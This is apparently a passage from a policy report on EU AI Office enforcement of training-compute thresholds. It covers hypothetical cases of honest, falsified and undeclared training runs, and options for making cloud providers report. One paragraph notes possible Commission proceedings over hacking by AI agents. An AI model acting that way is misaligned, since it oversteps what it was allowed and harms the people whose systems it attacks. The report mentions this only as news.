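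The AI Office might treat records that a cloud company volunteers as a lead, ask the developer for its own copies and cite only those in the findings. The developer would then have no automatic right to see the cloud company's version, but its outside experts could still find the original in the file. Getting the developer's consent first is safer, because a developer that has agreed to an attestation would have little basis for objecting when its cloud company supplies one.

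The problem extends beyond general-purpose models to proceedings about AI systems, for which the Commission is preparing a parallel regulation. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, broadly supports the draft's safeguards for file access but asks for stronger protection of third parties who supply information. Changes to the draft would not affect the rules already in force for models.

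### An honest run near the threshold

The developer of the hypothetical training run has two estimates of its compute, 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer notifies, the AI Office should accept the notification. The worst likely error is that a model slightly below the 10^25 FLOP threshold is classified as having systemic risk, and the developer can contest that classification. Cloud invoices would not help, because they are consistent with both estimates.

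If the developer relies on the lower estimate and does not notify, the AI Office should ask what training followed pre-training, because that estimate leaves only 10^23 FLOP below the threshold for fine-tuning and private synthetic data. A list of the later training stages, with the tokens processed in each, could settle the matter more easily than further argument about utilisation. If the total crosses the threshold, the developer should submit a late notification.

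A fine would be hard to justify if the developer had documented its assumptions and answered truthfully. The AI Office could argue that the developer should have foreseen that its model would meet the threshold, because the guidelines call for notification when this is "reasonably likely". But the guidelines aren't binding, and they allow estimates with a 30% error.

If the total is still uncertain after that answer, the AI Office should assess the model's capabilities instead. Epoch AI's 2025 list included two models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a model trained with about 10^25 FLOP may be well short of the most advanced. If tests confirm this, the AI Office could reasonably leave the model outside the systemic-risk class and check again when the developer next updates it. If the model performs as well as the most advanced models, it would be better to designate it.

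### A false file with consistent figures

In the falsified file, the developer has roughly halved the chip and token counts, and both formulas give 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Without other evidence, the AI Office has no basis for a fine. It should get the developer to confirm the chip count and the complete list of suppliers in a signed answer, then close the file. That answer would be useful later if it proved to be false.

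Suppose a former employee then sends the AI Office a contract for the missing 2,550 chips. The Office should ask the developer to explain it before opening proceedings, because the developer might have used the chips to serve users or run experiments. If the contract is genuine and covers the training period, the list of suppliers was false regardless of how the chips were used. If the training code also records a million steps instead of 507,000, the token count was false too.

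Here both inputs are wrong by almost the same proportion, so the two estimates still agree. An honest mistake would usually affect one input and make the estimates conflict. The matching errors are good evidence of intent, and together with the contract they should be enough to open proceedings for misleading information.

Proving the failure to notify would be harder, even with the true figures. The true token count puts pre-training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. The AI Office would need records of later training to show that total training compute exceeded it. If it can't find them, it should pursue only the false answers, so that the weaker claim about the threshold doesn't delay that case. It could separately consider designating the model based on its capabilities.

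### An undeclared model with a public estimate

Suppose a developer has released a model in the EU without notifying the Commission, and an outside group estimates from benchmark scores that training the model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If such an estimate can be wrong by a factor of five, the true figure could be between 6 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough evidence to justify questioning the developer, but far from enough to justify a fine.

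If the model is recent enough for the duty to apply already, the AI Office should ask how much compute the developer used and whether it distilled the model from a larger one. What the Office does next depends on the answer:

| Developer's answer | Next step |
|---|---|
| The model used more than 10^25 FLOP | Late notification, and proceedings if the developer knew or should have known |
| A credible lower figure, explained by distillation | No breach of the duty to notify, but possible designation |
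| A lower figure with no inputs or explanation | A second, more specific request, then an evaluation |
| No answer | Proceedings for failing to answer, and designation if tests support it |

The AI Office should test the model while it waits for the developer's reply. If the results match those of the most advanced models, the Office has good grounds for designation whatever the developer says, and the safety duties can begin before anyone settles the compute figure. If the results are mediocre, the public compute estimate was probably too high or the training inefficient, and the Office should spend less time on the case.

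### Staff, designations and fines so far

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit in charge of the new powers had 36 people in late July, close to Pisonero Hernández's figure of 40 safety staff. The first requests for information went to more than 30 companies, so the unit has little more than one person per company. It also has to follow up serious incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

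The AI Office has too few staff to investigate every estimate within 30% of the threshold. Fine proceedings are particularly time-consuming because they involve written findings, file access, a long reply and probably a court case. It makes sense to keep them for false answers and deliberate concealment, and to handle most doubtful models through requests or designation.

As of early December 2026, the Commission has announced no model designations under the AI Act and no fines on model providers. It designated ChatGPT in August under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), but that designation was unrelated to training compute.

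The Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The proceedings would concern hacking by the companies' AI agents. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies to incidents during testing, since the Act exempts research. The Commission's answer to that question would also matter for undeclared models that developers describe as research and keep inside the company.

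## What a reporting duty on compute providers would add

A legal duty on compute providers to report would help the AI Office most with developers that falsify or withhold information. In the cases above, the AI Office depended on a former employee to expose the falsified file and on an outside estimate to notice the undeclared model. In both cases, a cloud company would probably have had better evidence in its billing system.

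### Four possible duties

The lightest duty would make compute providers keep certain records for a fixed period and let the AI Office inspect them. The period should be at least five years, the time the Commission has to impose a fine, and ten would cover cases in which the Commission's requests restart the five-year period. Inspecting the right compute provider's records would expose the falsified file. But the AI Office would need to know which provider that was and have a reason to inspect its records, and it may lack both if the model is undeclared.

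A second option is to require compute providers to answer the Commission's requests, as other businesses already must under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office could then ask every large cloud company how many chip-hours it sold to a named developer in certain months. For the falsified file, the answers would total 7.2 million chip-hours instead of the declared 3.5 million, even if the developer had split its order between providers.

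The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed regulation on computing capacity and cloud services, would let national authorities question cloud companies about "a suspected infringement". If the AI Office's power to question these companies used the same wording, the Office could not ask about the falsified file, because the file raises no suspicion. The test in Article 91, whether the information is necessary to assess compliance, would work better.

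The third duty is to identify large customers. Erben and colleagues describe a scheme, similar to the EU's anti-money-laundering rules, in which cloud companies identify every customer with access to more than a set amount of compute. The records could cover the customer's corporate structure, its purpose in renting the chips and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The regulator could consult the records when it suspected someone, or cloud companies could report to it without being asked. Only the second approach would help find a developer that nobody suspects.

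The reporting threshold should be measured in chip-hours over a year. If it were instead 1,000 chips in use at one time, a developer could rent 999 for 300 days and complete practically the same training run as in the hypothetical example without being reported.

The fourth duty is to report large training runs as they happen. One possible trigger is 2.8 million chip-hours on what appears to be a single job, since H100s need at least that many to reach 10^25 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. The invented run would reach the trigger on day 24, five weeks before it crossed the threshold. A rule that allowed for 8-bit training would have to halve the trigger. The report would then arrive on day 12, but the AI Office would also receive more reports about runs that never cross the threshold.

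| Duty | What the AI Office would learn | Would it catch the falsified file? | Would it catch the undeclared model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records | Nothing until it inspects | Yes, if it inspects the right company | Only after another source raises suspicion |
| Answer requests | Chip-hours and dates for a named customer | Yes, if it can ask without suspecting a breach | Only once it has a developer to ask about |
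| Identify large customers | Who rents large amounts of compute | Yes, if the entries include chip-hours | It would reveal the developer but not the model |
| Report large runs | That a customer seems to be training a large model | Yes, if the AI Office compares the report with the file | Yes, probably before release |

In the case of the falsified file, a power to question compute providers would be almost as useful as live reporting, and much cheaper. Of the four duties, automatic reporting of large customers would add the most on its own, because the AI Office has no other routine way to learn which developers rent enough chips to reach the threshold. None of the duties would settle a case near the threshold, and neither would a voluntary attestation.

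### What the AI Office would gain

Under the voluntary approach, a developer chooses whether to ask its cloud company for a statement, and a developer hiding a run has no reason to ask. A reporting duty would remove that choice. Erben and colleagues think the main advantage of cloud data is that the regulator could check the size of a training run without relying on the developer's reports.

A reporting duty would also benefit cloud companies. A company that volunteers a customer's records risks breaching its contract and losing the customer. If the law required the disclosure, the company could tell the customer that it had no choice and that its competitors would have had to do the same.

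A reporting duty would also need its own penalties, because the fines in Article 101 of the AI Act apply only to model providers. In its cloud proposal, the European Commission leaves the penalties for cloud companies to the member states and lists factors they must consider, including the company's EU turnover. Letting the Commission impose the fines itself would be simpler for a duty that serves a single EU regulator.

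Early warning would matter most for developers that don't notify. The AI Office could write to the developer of the invented run during training, while logs and staff memories were fresh. An honest developer that had overlooked its duty could then correct the mistake before release. However, a trigger based on single jobs would miss short bursts of later training. Twelve days of reinforcement learning on 5,000 chips take 1.44 million chip-hours, about half the trigger, but can push a model over the threshold. A yearly total for each customer would include these bursts.

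### Objections within the EU

The number of chips a developer uses, and when it uses them, can reveal its plans, and Erben and colleagues expect cloud companies may resist measures that compromise their clients' confidentiality. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, says that training compute "could be highly sensitive information". But the paper raises this while discussing companies that modify someone else's model. It notes that developers would disclose the figure to the authorities but not to those companies, and does not object.

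The AI Office can already obtain compute figures from developers, so the better reply to the confidentiality objection is to limit what cloud companies send. The AI Office needs quantities, dates and the customer's identity, but no prices, code or data. Collecting the records in one place would still carry some risk, because a single leak could expose the plans of many developers. Cloud companies could reduce this risk by reporting only customers' names and yearly totals, and keeping the details until the AI Office asked for them.

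The cost of the duty would depend on the size limit. At one million chip-hours a year, the duty would cover any customer that kept about 115 chips running all year, which would cost the customer roughly €2 million at the price assumed earlier. Most of these customers would never train a model near the threshold. A limit of 2.8 million chip-hours would cover far fewer customers. Identifying customers and totalling their bills should be fairly cheap. Recognising training runs would need more equipment and staff, and would produce false alarms.

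The AI Office's 36-person enforcement unit would also have to read the reports. For comparison, the European Commission plans 25 full-time posts to implement its entire cloud proposal. Software could routinely compare customer names with the list of notifications, but someone would still have to investigate the mismatches.

Splitting a run between cloud providers is a more serious problem, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a determined developer might evade oversight this way. Whether it works depends on the trigger. If the developer of the invented run rented 2,450 chips from one provider and 2,550 from another, both providers would still reach the trigger of 2.8 million chip-hours, on days 48 and 46. If the developer split the run equally among three providers, each would sell only 2.4 million chip-hours and none would report.

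With a limit of one million, the developer would need at least eight suppliers. Using them all on one model at the same time would be expensive and slow, but giving each a separate stage would be easier. The AI Office would have to add up the reports itself, and a developer could prevent this by renting through several shell companies. The solution is to identify beneficial owners, so that orders from related companies count together.

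A duty on cloud companies would not cover a developer that trains on its own chips. The EU could extend the duty to anyone who operates a large cluster, but such a developer would then be reporting on itself.

Independent auditors would be a better answer, and the European Commission has drafted rules that could serve as a model. Under its cloud proposal, a company seeking recognition at one of the three higher levels of "sovereignty", meaning independence from foreign control, would have to pay for an independent audit. In the year before the audit, the auditor could not have sold the company other services related to the matters under review, and the fee could not depend on the result. An audit of chip use at a developer's own data centre could follow the same rules, but it would cost more than a cloud company's report and would still depend on access to the site.

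### Data centres outside the EU

The hardest objection is that about 75% of data centres lie outside Europe. Erben and colleagues cite this figure, which covers data centres of every kind. The share of large training runs outside Europe may well be different.

Where a cloud company is based matters as much as where its data centers are. According to the European Commission, three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market. The EU could require any company that sells cloud services in Europe to report its large customers anywhere in the world, and these three would have a lot to lose by refusing. But a smaller American firm that rents chips only to American developers would have no European sales to lose, and a developer that wanted to hide a training run could use such a firm.

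Such a demand could also conflict with foreign law, and other governments could accuse the EU of inconsistency. In the same proposal, the European Commission complains that large cloud companies are subject to foreign laws that require access to data beyond those countries' borders. A European rule requiring records from Texas would do something similar, although it would cover billing totals rather than customers' files.

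The EU could instead require developers that want to sell a model in the EU to use only compute providers that have agreed to answer the AI Office's questions. The Commission could enforce this rule by restricting the model's access to the market. The rule would work well for companies that list their suppliers honestly. In the falsified file, however, the developer could name a supplier that had signed the agreement and leave out one that had not. The omission would clearly breach the rule, but the rule would not help the AI Office discover it.

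Agreements with other governments could cover the hidden supplier. The EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen has acknowledged that the United States opposes international regulation. The proposed body might not have access to cloud records, and without the United States it could not compel many of the most important companies to cooperate.

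A change in American law could make cooperation more useful. The law firm King & Spalding describes a package of bills in the US Senate that would impose federal oversight on frontier models and the data centres that support them. One bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models. If American authorities also collected data on training runs, the EU could negotiate to receive some of it, but an intelligence agency might be reluctant to share it.

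Executive Order 14110, which the US government has since revoked, required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers training highly capable models. Insurance Journal (2024) reported a Commerce Department proposal for mandatory reporting on frontier models and computing clusters.

### Who has argued for or against a duty

Erben and colleagues set out the options but do not recommend a reporting duty, and they write that they do not mean to propose a particular verification regime. They find the legal authority for access to cloud data unclear and warn that regulated companies could see very intrusive checks as heavy-handed. Heim, one of the four authors, has supported a legal duty in other work.

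Some civil society groups want the EU to be able to verify compute declarations, which a reporting duty on cloud companies would allow. The open letter that Uuk describes calls for this capacity, which the EU could also build by adding staff and audits.

The unsigned industry paper in the German register proposes to reduce the work on compute by raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and no longer requiring developers to track the compute used for synthetic data. It does not discuss a reporting duty on cloud companies. The higher threshold would make such a duty less work, because cloud companies would have far fewer customers to report.

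Cloud companies and their trade groups have been disputing a different issue, the sovereignty rules in the cloud proposal. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) presents the objections of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. *Cloud and AI development act* (European Parliament Research, 2026), a briefing for members of the Parliament, reports that several European organisations support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. A reporting duty would also fall largely on American companies and could meet the same complaint, even if it applied equally to European ones.

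### Is a duty in any EU proposal?

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. Its provisions on research, data centres and sovereignty would not require cloud companies to report customers or training runs. Article 15 would have the Commission monitor how much computing capacity the EU has and needs, which requires totals rather than customers' names. Article 26 would let national authorities question cloud companies and their staff, inspect their premises and copy records, but only to decide whether a cloud service qualifies for recognition under the sovereignty rules. The AI Office could not use those powers to check a notification.

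The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July without adding a reporting duty on compute providers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, and none of them is such a duty. The Commission cannot add one through its power to adjust the compute threshold, so the Parliament and the member states' governments would have to amend the Act again. The July amendment took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to publication, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and a new burden on cloud companies would probably be more controversial.

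The smallest useful change would be to extend Article 91 to compute providers and require them to keep the relevant records. The Parliament and the governments could also add a customer identification requirement to the cloud proposal, which was still going through the legislative process in mid-November. They would then have to give the AI Office access to the results, because the proposal relies on national authorities to supervise cloud companies.
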